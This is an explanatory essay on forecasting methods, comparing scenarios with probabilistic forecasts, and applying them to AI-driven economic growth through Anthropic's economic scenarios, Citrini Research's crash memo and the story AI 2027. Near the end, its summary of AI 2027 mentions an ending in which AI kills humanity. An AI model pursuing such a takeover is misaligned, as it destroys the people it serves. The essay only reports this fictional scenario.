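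Open Philanthropy's longer-range estimate has the same structure. In 2021 Davidson multiplied his one-in-three chance that advanced AI would cause explosive growth by a 30 percent chance that such AI arrives this century. He regarded both figures as minimums, so their product, about 10 percent, is also a minimum. His own estimate of the probability of growth above 30 percent by 2100 was about 30 percent. Spread evenly over the 79 years, that is about 3 percent for any seven-year period. But the chance should rise as AI improves, so a low probability for 2033 is compatible with a much higher one for the century.

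## How a scenario differs from a probabilistic forecast

Many well-known accounts of AI-driven growth are scenarios, which describe what would follow from stated assumptions without giving a probability. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of a defined outcome by a defined date. For example, an account of how growth could pass 15 percent once AI does half of all work is a scenario, while a statement that growth has a 5 percent chance of passing 15 percent by the end of 2033 is a forecast. Someone can accept both, because the scenario's reasoning can be correct even if its assumptions are unlikely to come true.

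| | Scenario | Probabilistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Assumptions, and a causal account of what follows from them | A precise question, base rates and current evidence |
| What comes out | A description of a possible future | A probability |
| How to judge it | Check whether the steps follow and whether it exposes a neglected risk | Compare many forecasts with what happened |
| How it can fail | It omits an important possibility, or readers mistake a convincing story for a likely one | The forecaster is overconfident, or the question is too narrow to help with a decision |

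The scenario fails if AI does half of all work and growth stays at 3 percent, or if the scenario's steps contradict one another. It doesn't fail just because AI never does that much work.

A forecast needs a question that later events can settle. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recommends a "clairvoyance test", in which a clairvoyant must be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will AI transform the economy?" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "transform" means.

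### Scoring forecasts

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* defines as the sum of squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 percent chance, and therefore a 30 percent chance of not happening, scores as follows:

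event happens: (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18

event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a 50 percent forecast scores 0.5 whatever happens. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 percent can expect to score 0.42 by saying so and 0.50 by claiming 90 percent.

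The outcome of a single forecast about a rare event is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Suppose a sceptical economist puts the chance of 15 percent growth by 2033 at 5 percent, and an optimistic one puts it at 20 percent. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.005 and 0.08, where lower is better, but both economists thought this result more likely than not. Even if 5 percent is exactly right, it would take about 34 such independent questions before the sceptic's expected lead exceeded two standard errors.

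Political forecasters can build up such records because many of their questions have answers within months. The psychologist Philip Tetlock took part in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, and his team studied over a million forecasts of more than 500 events. Scoblic and Tetlock report that his best forecasters scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But they concede that even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing three to five years ahead, and the 2033 deadline is further away.

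Records of longer-range forecasts take decades to collect. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues asked experts questions in 1988 and 1997 that they could not fully score until 2022. Their study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

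### Wack's case for scenarios

Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, argues in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that forecasts are usually accurate because the world usually changes slowly, but that they fail when companies need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that American output would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it fell by 1.8 percent. Wack did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. *Limits of Prediction*, an essay in a CIA journal, similarly argues that intelligence analysts do well when they extend present trends but do no better than chance when they forecast a break from the norm.

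Wack found most scenarios useless too. Shell's French company had combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four possible futures. None of them helped managers make a decision. The planners made more progress by separating what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning the consequences of events that had already occurred. After heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin, for example, one can predict that the river will be high at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares in about a week.

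They then compared each oil exporter's reserves with its ability to spend oil revenue, and found that no country had plenty of both. Countries with huge reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, would earn more than they could use, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground, while importers needed more oil every year. In September 1972 the planners presented Shell's top managers with a group of scenarios in which a supply disruption came in 1975, about two years later than the actual disruption in the autumn of 1973.

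The planners also worked out what would have to happen for oil supply to keep up with demand. They called this the "three-miracles" scenario, because it required enormous discoveries, producers willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 percent chance of yielding enough. If supply depended on three provinces with independent chances, the chance that all three would succeed was only 2.7 percent. Managers could then see that their usual plans were themselves based on an unlikely scenario.

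Even so, Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

Harvard Business Review (2013) says Shell's method was never really about predicting the future. But Wack called the disruption the most likely outcome, and by 1973 he considered it inevitable. This amounts to a high-probability forecast, although he gave no number. He was also writing about his own department's work 12 years after the oil embargo, when everyone knew which scenarios had come true. According to Scoblic and Tetlock, forecasters complain that no consistent evidence supports the claimed benefits of scenario planning.

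Relying on imagination also has a drawback in ordinary years. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 20-year study of expert forecasts, that simple formulas extending the recent past beat the experts. Wack's best evidence is that the preparations could be useful even though the date was wrong. A manager who had prepared for a disruption in 1975 was better placed in 1973 than one who had planned for steady growth.

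### The dispute over climate scenarios

Some writers object on principle to assigning probabilities under "deep uncertainty", when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or how likely its outcomes are. They think any probability would be invented, and its precision would mislead people.

Nuclear war was an early example, because nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers. Scoblic and Tetlock describe how the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to calculate the best nuclear strategy. The model left out so many important variables that the strategy it produced was to send old turboprop bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned to scenarios as a substitute for the missing experience.

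The same disagreement arose over climate change. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century without assigning them probabilities. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. He defined risk as probability times consequences, so policymakers could not manage the risk if experts gave them only the consequences.

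Suppose protection costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $60 billion if a disaster occurred. On average, it is worth buying only if the disaster is more than about 17 percent likely. Without a probability, a government might instead compare how much it would regret each mistake. Buying unnecessary protection would waste $10 billion, while going without needed protection would lose a net $50 billion, so the government would buy protection however unlikely the disaster was. Shell's planners made a similar comparison when they asked how much the company would regret its preparations if the oil disruption came 5 or 15 years late.

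In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is likeliest. Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios. Emissions depend on decisions that people have yet to make, and a published probability could influence those decisions. Counting scenarios doesn't produce a valid probability either. If 10 of 40 scenarios had very high emissions, equal weights would give such emissions a 25 percent chance. Writing ten more scenarios of the same kind would raise the figure to 40 percent, although nothing in the world had changed.

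Separating people's decisions from the consequences of those decisions resolves part of the disagreement. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, estimated how the chance of dangerous climate change depends on the path of emissions. Similarly, an economist could estimate the probability of fast growth with and without a long pause in AI development, without guessing whether governments will impose one. But someone deciding today whether to build a data centre still needs to estimate how likely a pause is.

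Later events gave Schneider's side some support, because readers assumed a probability for a scenario published without one. Climate researchers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions pathway, yet the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientific and popular writing widely described it as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged people to stop treating this worst case as the most likely outcome.

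Some doubted that the correction was needed or useful. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, disputed their account. He said Hausfather had earlier argued that continuing to burn fossil fuels would probably cause about 3°C of warming, compared with the usual estimate of 3 to 5°C. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not consider the change very substantive.

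Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 by arguing that it matched total carbon dioxide emissions so far. Hausfather and Peters replied that newer scenarios with much lower emissions later in the century fit better by the same test. A match over the early years is weak evidence when the scenarios differ mainly in later years. The population formula from 1960 also seemed accurate for decades before it failed.

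### How detail affects judgement

Adding an event to a story can only make the whole story less likely, since that event has to happen too, but it can also make the story more convincing. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, and published the results in 1983.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The more detailed event seemed more than three times as likely, although it could not happen without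 the simpler one.

Other pairs of questions produced smaller differences. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, but put the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. In a separate test with 245 students, the estimated chance was 2.2 percent for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people in North America and 3.1 percent for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

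Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have reminded people of a real possibility that the other group had overlooked. In that case, 0.14 percent was too low, and the scenario did what Wack wanted scenarios to do. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth.

Tetlock later found a related error when he asked experts to break a forecast into many scenarios. According to Collins, one exercise was about whether Canada would break up, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. Experts first gave the basic outcomes probabilities that added up to 100 percent. They then judged more detailed futures, which combined election results, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. The probabilities they gave these futures added up to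 158 percent on average.

Tetlock calls experts who rely on one big idea "hedgehogs" and more open-minded experts who combine many ideas "foxes". Foxes usually forecast better, but they did worst with detailed futures, giving them probabilities that added up to 209 percent. When Tetlock asked them to make the probabilities total 100 percent again, they did not return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter account of Tetlock's book, LeCompte calls the evidence of lower accuracy limited. He adds that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was stronger for experts than for non-specialists, and stronger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same.

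This difference explains why scaling the total back to 100 percent may not help. Suppose someone gives the status quo an 80 percent chance and change a 20 percent chance. They then imagine four ways change could happen and give each 15 percent, which makes 60 percent for change and 140 percent in total. If they scale everything down proportionally, change ends up with 43 percent, more than twice the original estimate, even though they have learned nothing new.

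People can make the same error when judging detailed stories about AI, whether the stories end in an economic explosion or in mass unemployment. Asking about frequencies can partly correct it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 percent of students gave a higher estimate for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent made this mistake. A reader can apply this to growth by imagining 100 versions of the next seven years and counting those in which every event in the story happens.

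### Multiplying the steps

Another remedy is to write down every assumption and multiply the probabilities. Moll and Imas, for example, list five assumptions that they think double-digit growth requires. They do not give probabilities, but if each had a 70 percent chance and all five were independent, the chance that they all hold would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.17

A story can therefore have a 17 percent chance of happening even though every step in it is more likely than not. If each step had a 90 percent chance, the story's chance would be 59 percent, and at 50 percent per step it would be 3 percent.

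However, the assumptions are probably not independent. The correct calculation uses the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have already happened:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

If AI has spread quickly through the economy, it is probably capable enough to do much of the research too. Suppose one unknown fact, such as how easily AI can learn new jobs, affects all five steps. There is a 60 percent chance that AI learns them easily, in which case each step has a 95 percent chance of succeeding. Otherwise each has a 32.5 percent chance. Each step still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now 47 percent. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 70 percent.

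The calculation also covers only one route to the outcome. Moll and Imas's assumption about automated research is probably unnecessary if machines can do all production, and dropping it raises the estimate from 17 to 24 percent if the steps are independent. Other routes would also raise the total. If the five-step route has a 17 percent chance and two other independent routes have a 10 percent chance each, the chance that at least one leads to the outcome is about 33 percent.

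Splitting a forecast into many steps can bias the answer downwards, even when every step is necessary. Suppose fast automation really has a 70 percent chance, and a forecaster divides it into five parts: capable models, enough chips, low prices, legal permission and willing managers. For the product to be 70 percent, each part needs an average probability of 93 percent, given the parts before it. A cautious forecaster who gives each part 80 percent ends up with 33 percent, less than half the true chance.

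Dividing an outcome into alternative routes made Tetlock's experts overestimate its probability, while dividing one route into successive steps can make people underestimate it. In both cases people adjust the probabilities of the parts too little. One check is to apply the same method to the opposite outcome. A sceptic could list five conditions for growth to stay below 15 percent, such as persistent research bottlenecks, expensive robots and no new wartime mobilisation. If their probabilities also multiplied to 17 percent, the two outcomes would add up to 34 percent instead of 100. At least one list would then contain unnecessary steps or probabilities that were too low.

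### Combining the methods

A conditional forecast takes a scenario's opening assumption as given and estimates the chance of what follows. This can show where two people disagree. Suppose one economist thinks there is a 2 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2033, and another thinks the chance is 25 percent. When asked about a world in which AI does 30 percent of tasks by 2030, they answer 40 and 50 percent. If such growth can happen only in that world, the first economist must think that world has a 5 percent chance, and the second 50 percent. They largely agree about the economics, so they should argue about how likely AI is to do that many tasks by 2030. However, nobody can score their conditional forecasts if AI does not reach 30 percent of tasks by then.

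Forecasters can also attach probabilities to a set of scenarios. The scenarios must not overlap and must cover every possibility, or the probabilities will not add up to 100 percent. Ranges work better than detailed stories, since any one story is almost certain to be wrong in some detail. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Share of today's tasks that AI does by 2033 | Probability | Chance of 15 percent growth in that case | Contribution |
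|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 55% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 10–30% | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30–60% | 15% | 15% | 2.3% |
| Over 60% | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.8% |

The two least likely ranges contribute about four fifths of the total, so a forecaster who studied only the most likely future would miss most of the risk.

Early indicators connect a distant scenario to questions that people can answer soon. Scoblic and Tetlock use the example of four futures that RAND imagined for China in 2050, from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". These differ so widely that they give a government little idea of what to do. In an interview for Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic criticises scenario planners who talk as if nothing constrained the future.

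For the "Triumphant China" future, he and Tetlock propose a cluster of short-term questions, such as whether China would control a particular island by the end of 2020 and whether its GDP would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. No single answer would show whether that future is coming, but several forecasts moving in the same direction would be a reason to reconsider how likely it is. CSET's *Future Indices* describes a similar project, Foretell, in which a crowd of forecasters answers specific questions linked to larger scenarios about technology and security.

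An indicator is useful if its probability differs greatly between scenarios. Suppose a sharp rise in total factor productivity (TFP) growth by 2029 has a 60 percent chance if the economy is heading for 15 percent growth and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Someone who initially puts the chance of such explosive growth at 5 percent should raise it to 24 percent if TFP growth rises sharply, and lower it to about 2 percent if it doesn't.

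They need not wait until 2029 to update. At the start, these numbers imply a 12.5 percent chance of the sharp rise. If good forecasters later put it at 30 percent, the chance of explosive growth should increase to

0.30 × 24% + 0.70 × 2.3% = 8.8%

This holds only if whatever changed the forecasters' minds affects explosive growth only through TFP. The indicator also has to distinguish the scenarios early, which total emissions did not do in the dispute over RCP8.5. AI companies' spending on data centres, for example, would be a poor indicator because it could rise rapidly for several years whether the acceleration was lasting or just a temporary investment boom.

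People who already favour a scenario may choose indicators that are likely to confirm it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought negotiate bets on the issues that divide them and keep a public record of who honours the bets. In the debate over AI and growth, each side would have to state before 2029 how much a sharp rise in TFP growth, or the lack of one, would change the probability it gives the scenario.

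## Three AI scenarios examined

Three accounts of AI's economic future have drawn wide attention. In the most extreme case from Anthropic's economists, output grows by 15 percent a year while unemployment triples. In an essay by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, AI works as well as its makers hope and causes a slump. *AI 2027*, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, ends with machines far more capable than people. All three assume fast AI progress but differ on how the rest of the economy would respond.

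### Anthropic's three economies

Anthropic's paper, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, follows the American economy from 2026 to January 2030. Its model divides all work into tasks, and three inputs determine AI's effect on productivity: the share of tasks within AI's reach, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much each use saves. As in the forecasts based on Hulten's theorem, these multiply:

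rise in total factor productivity (TFP) ≈ 0.6 × reach × use × gain

The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the gain is in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 in the three scenarios).

| January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
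| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each of the three main inputs is only 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as large. The formula gives a TFP gain of 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 14 percent in the extreme one (13 percent in the exact solution).

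The remaining extra output comes from capital. Automation raises the return on machines, so investors supply more of them, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI. That contributes more to output than the TFP gain does. Anthropic's economists also tested other assumptions about how readily investors respond. The extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent if capital is slow to arrive, and rises to 43 percent if investors supply any amount at an unchanged return.

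Unemployment comes from a separate part of the model. About 62 percent of workers have cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and AI affects only those. People who lose these jobs must look for work elsewhere, which takes time, and the model assumes that employers cut cognitive wages only gradually. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages end up 11.5 percent below the path without AI, while all other wages are 34 percent above it. If cognitive wages could adjust at once, unemployment would be 3.1 percent instead of 11.9 percent, but those wages would be 42 percent lower. The higher unemployment figure therefore depends partly on a guess about how slowly pay adjusts.

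Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports the fall in labour's share from 60 to 45 percent alongside a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The 60 percent is a conventional value for the whole economy and the 53 percent is a different measure, so the record low doesn't mean that the country is already halfway to the extreme scenario.

### Fifteen percent growth without a research loop

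The model behind the extreme scenario contains almost no feedback loop, although the scenario is widely quoted in arguments about self-reinforcing growth. Research receives a fixed share of GDP on top of its usual trend, so when AI raises GDP, the research budget grows too. In the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger than otherwise, but only 0.6 percent larger by January 2030.

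New ideas also don't improve AI in this model. Anthropic's economists chose the path of AI progress, and they write that any gains from AI improving AI are "hard-coded" into the productivity inputs. They add that the model cannot produce a singularity and that its research effects are probably a lower bound. They therefore assume the result of a strong research loop and calculate its effects on jobs and output, so the scenario is not evidence that the loop is strong.

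The 15 percent growth rate would probably not last either. The paper's projections end in January 2030, but its curves for reach and use can be extended. AI performs 17 percent of all tasks in January 2029, 30 percent a year later, then 42, 51 and 57 percent over the next three years. The ceiling is 62 percent, because the model leaves out robots that could do physical work. The yearly increase in AI's share of tasks falls from 13 percentage points to about 5, and economic growth would slow too unless the savings on each task rose much faster. News reports that the economy would double every four and a half years repeat a calculation that holds only if growth stays at its 2030 rate.

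### How $44 trillion reached the headlines

The paper states that its scenarios are not predictions and have no probabilities attached. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported this when the paper launched in September. Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, told Axios that people have some choice over which future arrives. Other coverage was less precise, such as Open's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*, which said that the company "projects" faster growth.

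The dollar figures come from an interactive website that accompanies Anthropic's paper *What will our economic future look like?*. In 2025 prices, GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, $36.3 trillion in the substantial one and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one. On 17 October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark cited the extreme scenario's figure in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. According to Financial Express, he said that "one internal economic model" suggested GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year.

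Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, restated this as AI increasing American output by "almost 50%". The same $44.4 trillion gives three different percentages, depending on what it is compared with.

| Compared with | GDP there, 2025 prices | Increase to $44.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 without AI | $33.5 trillion | 32% |
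| Mid-2026 | $31.7 trillion | 40% |
| 2024 | $29.7 trillion | 49% |

Reuters compared $44 trillion with a current level of "just over $30 trillion", which gives a figure close to the one in the last row. But that comparison includes the growth of about 2 percent a year that would happen without AI. In the model, AI contributes only the 32 percent, or about $11 trillion.

The press also exaggerated how much work AI does in this scenario. Financial Express wrote that AI would perform "almost all knowledge-based tasks", but in the paper it performs almost half of today's cognitive work. The error probably came from the website, which describes AI as better than people at the vast majority of these tasks and as doing nearly all of them autonomously. In the paper, AI can do 80 percent of cognitive work, and people use it for 60 percent of that, or 48 percent of the total. AI works alone in nine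 tenths of those cases, so it does about 43 percent of cognitive work by itself.

The difference affects the GDP figure. In the paper's equations for an economy where workers can change occupations instantly, raising AI's share of cognitive work from half to nearly all increases the GDP gain from about 43 percent to more than 120 percent. The newspaper description and the $44 trillion figure belong to different scenarios.

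Clark has sounded more cautious on other occasions. He earlier predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent, and in September he told NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI would become very good but "make its way into the economy more slowly". Slow adoption rules out the extreme scenario however capable the models are, because that scenario requires AI use to rise in three and a half years from 10 to 60 percent of the tasks it can do.

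Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits when customers, investors and governments expect large effects. Its economists also set the starting value for AI's reach from data on how people use Claude. But they published every equation and input, and outside economists who doubt fast growth, including Daron Acemoglu and Ben Moll, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. The commercial interest is more reason to be cautious about which scenario an executive quotes than about the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat.

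Anthropic lists reviewers' criticisms that remain unresolved. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, others thought the modest scenario understated what is already visible in the data, and more than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

### When the three paths separate

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that AI performed about 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. The paper's curves imply the following shares for later dates.

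| Share of all tasks AI performs | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.6% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI is improving and spreading. Judging by the table, two years is more realistic than one. The starting estimate is rough, because surveys count firms that use AI at all rather than the share of tasks they use it for. An error of a percentage point or two could hide the difference between the paths in mid-2027, but would be unlikely to do so in mid-2028. By then, the extreme scenario requires AI's share of work to be more than eight times what it was in mid-2026.

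The model leaves out recessions, financial crises and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs. In the extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, and all the extra output becomes income for the owners of capital. Anthropic's economists assume that someone buys that output, while Citrini Research assumes the opposite in its scenario.

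### Citrini Research's downward spiral

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with the entrepreneur Alap Shah and published on 22 February 2026, is a fictional investment memo dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. The preface calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives no probability.

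At first, AI raises profits and productivity, and layoffs please investors. Then the loop takes hold:

better AI → white-collar layoffs → lower consumer spending → pressure on profits → more spending on AI → more layoffs

The essay describes this as a feedback loop with "no natural brake". Falling sales would normally make firms cut investment, which would slow the AI build-out, but Citrini Research argues that firms pay for AI out of their wage bill. In its example, a company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, while its spending on AI quadruples.

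Each step needs an assumption that the story supplies but does not test.

| Step | What it needs | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads to layoffs | AI replaces most white-collar workers it touches, and firms adopt it within about two years | Adoption usually starts slowly, and AI may help workers instead |
| Layoffs reduce spending | Workers find only much worse jobs, and government support comes too late | Governments can replace lost income |
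| Total demand falls | Nobody else spends the money that firms save | Lower prices and higher profits lead to other spending |
| Weak sales lead to more AI | Firms can replace still more people at a low price | Computing becomes more expensive as demand for it rises |

The company example shows how to estimate the strength of the loop. Workers lose $30 million in wages. If they would have spent 90 percent of it and have no other income, their spending falls by $27 million. But AI suppliers receive an extra $15 million, and the company keeps the other $15 million as profit or passes it on in lower prices. Suppose the suppliers spend half of their share within the country and the rest on imported equipment, while shareholders and customers spend 40 percent of theirs. Together they spend $13.5 million, which offsets half of the workers' cut and leaves total demand down by $13.5 million.

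For the loop to continue at full strength, that loss of sales would have to make firms cut another $30 million of wages, or $2.20 for every dollar of lost sales. Even if nobody spent any of the gains, firms would have to cut $1.11 for every dollar. Spending cuts alone would therefore tend to fade from one round to the next. The loop can last only if weak sales make firms automate far more than they otherwise would, or if AI keeps improving for other reasons and causes new layoffs each year. In the second case, progress outside the loop drives the layoffs, and the spending cuts only make their effects worse.

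In the essay, debt strengthens the loop. White-collar incomes support much of the $13 trillion American mortgage market, and private lenders have financed software companies whose customers can now build their own programs. If borrowers default, banks and investors lose money and lend less, so a small fall in income can lead to a much larger fall in spending.

### The replies from Citadel Securities and Krugman

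Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a large trading firm, disputes how quickly the first step would happen. Daily use of AI at work looked stable in survey data, and job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near saturation. Citadel Securities argues that AI may improve itself without businesses adopting it in the same self-reinforcing way.

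The trading firm's argument about computing costs challenges the last step. Replacing many white-collar workers would take far more computing power than firms use now. That demand would raise the price of computing power, and firms would stop replacing people once a machine cost more than a worker. Citrini Research instead assumes that an AI programmer will eventually cost little more than the electricity it uses. Computer prices rose in the third quarter of 2026, which fits the trading firm's argument, although a chip shortage could end before 2028.

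Citadel Securities also argues that, because GDP adds up spending, output cannot rise unless some kind of spending rises too. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", the essay's term for output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. It is less effective against the essay's later events, because no accounting rule prevents an economy from growing through investment and then falling into recession when consumers and lenders pull back.

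The firm lists what a lasting collapse in demand would require: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, little new investment and unlimited computing power. A recession as large as the one in the essay would not need all of these. American unemployment came close to 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis, when machines had replaced very few people. The conditions make more sense as requirements for the stronger claim that nothing would stop the spiral.

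In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman accepts that AI may destroy whole industries, as streaming did to video rental shops. But he knows of no case in which such disruption caused an economic crisis while it was under way. Workers and investors who lose money will spend less. But if AI makes products cheaper, everyone else can afford more, so demand moves to other parts of the economy instead of disappearing.

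He allows one exception. If the losers had borrowed heavily, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but it is very close to the essay's scenario involving mortgages and private loans. His dispute with the essay is therefore partly about how much debt the affected workers and firms carry, which could be judged better from lenders' data than from either essay.

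Spending in 2026 offers some evidence on the third step. The National Memo argued that richer households have been spending their gains from shares. If so, owners of capital do spend some of what they receive, though a crash like the one in the essay could end that spending.

In a milder outcome, workers could miss out on AI's gains for decades without any collapse in demand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times sided mainly with the critics but considered a comparison with the "Engels' pause", the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period around 1800 when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Anthropic's extreme scenario resembles this outcome, with higher unemployment than in Citrini Research's memo (11.9 against 10.2 percent) but a booming economy.

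### Whether the essay moved the market

The essay appeared on a Sunday, and the Dow Jones share index fell by about 800 points the next day. Krugman wrote that the essay "may have played a role", and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the week's dip may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Neither claimed to know how large the essay's effect was.

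Investors had other reasons to sell. The Supreme Court had just ruled against much of President Trump's tariff policy, and he had responded with new tariffs. Brady (2026) reported that European markets were falling on the Tuesday as a 10 percent tariff took effect. Krugman also mentions fears of an attack on Iran. Because of these other causes, a fall in the whole index doesn't show how much the essay contributed. A better test would be whether the companies the essay names as victims, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell further than similar companies it left out. Even a clear result would only show that the essay changed investors' minds, not that its economics were right.

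The essay's scenario is specific enough to check. Job openings fall below 5.5 million in October 2026, software companies begin defaulting on loans in mid-2027, and shares crash that November. If these events don't happen on schedule, the essay's timetable is wrong, but its mechanism could still operate later. It would be stronger evidence against the mechanism if white-collar layoffs became widespread and total spending kept growing, because the third step would have failed.

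### *AI 2027* and its grade

Anthropic lists *AI 2027* among the best comparisons for its extreme scenario. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI does more and more of the company's research. AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027 and about 50 by that September. By the end of 2027, the company has superhuman AI. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills humanity; in the other, developers slow down and keep control.

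AI 2027 differs from the other two scenarios because it came with forecasts of computing power, the date when AI could outperform the best programmers, and the speed of progress after that. Its authors assigned probabilities to different dates and chose one path for the narrative. The year in the title was close to the single year they considered most likely, but the story's dates were not the points by which they thought the event more likely than not. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, and some of his colleagues expected it later.

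The assumptions in the numerical models behind a detailed story can also guarantee its conclusion. One version of the forecasters' timelines model assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 50 months (5 / 0.1), however short the tasks are at the start. A physicist who blogs as titotal raised this objection in 2025, and the forecasters later replaced the model.

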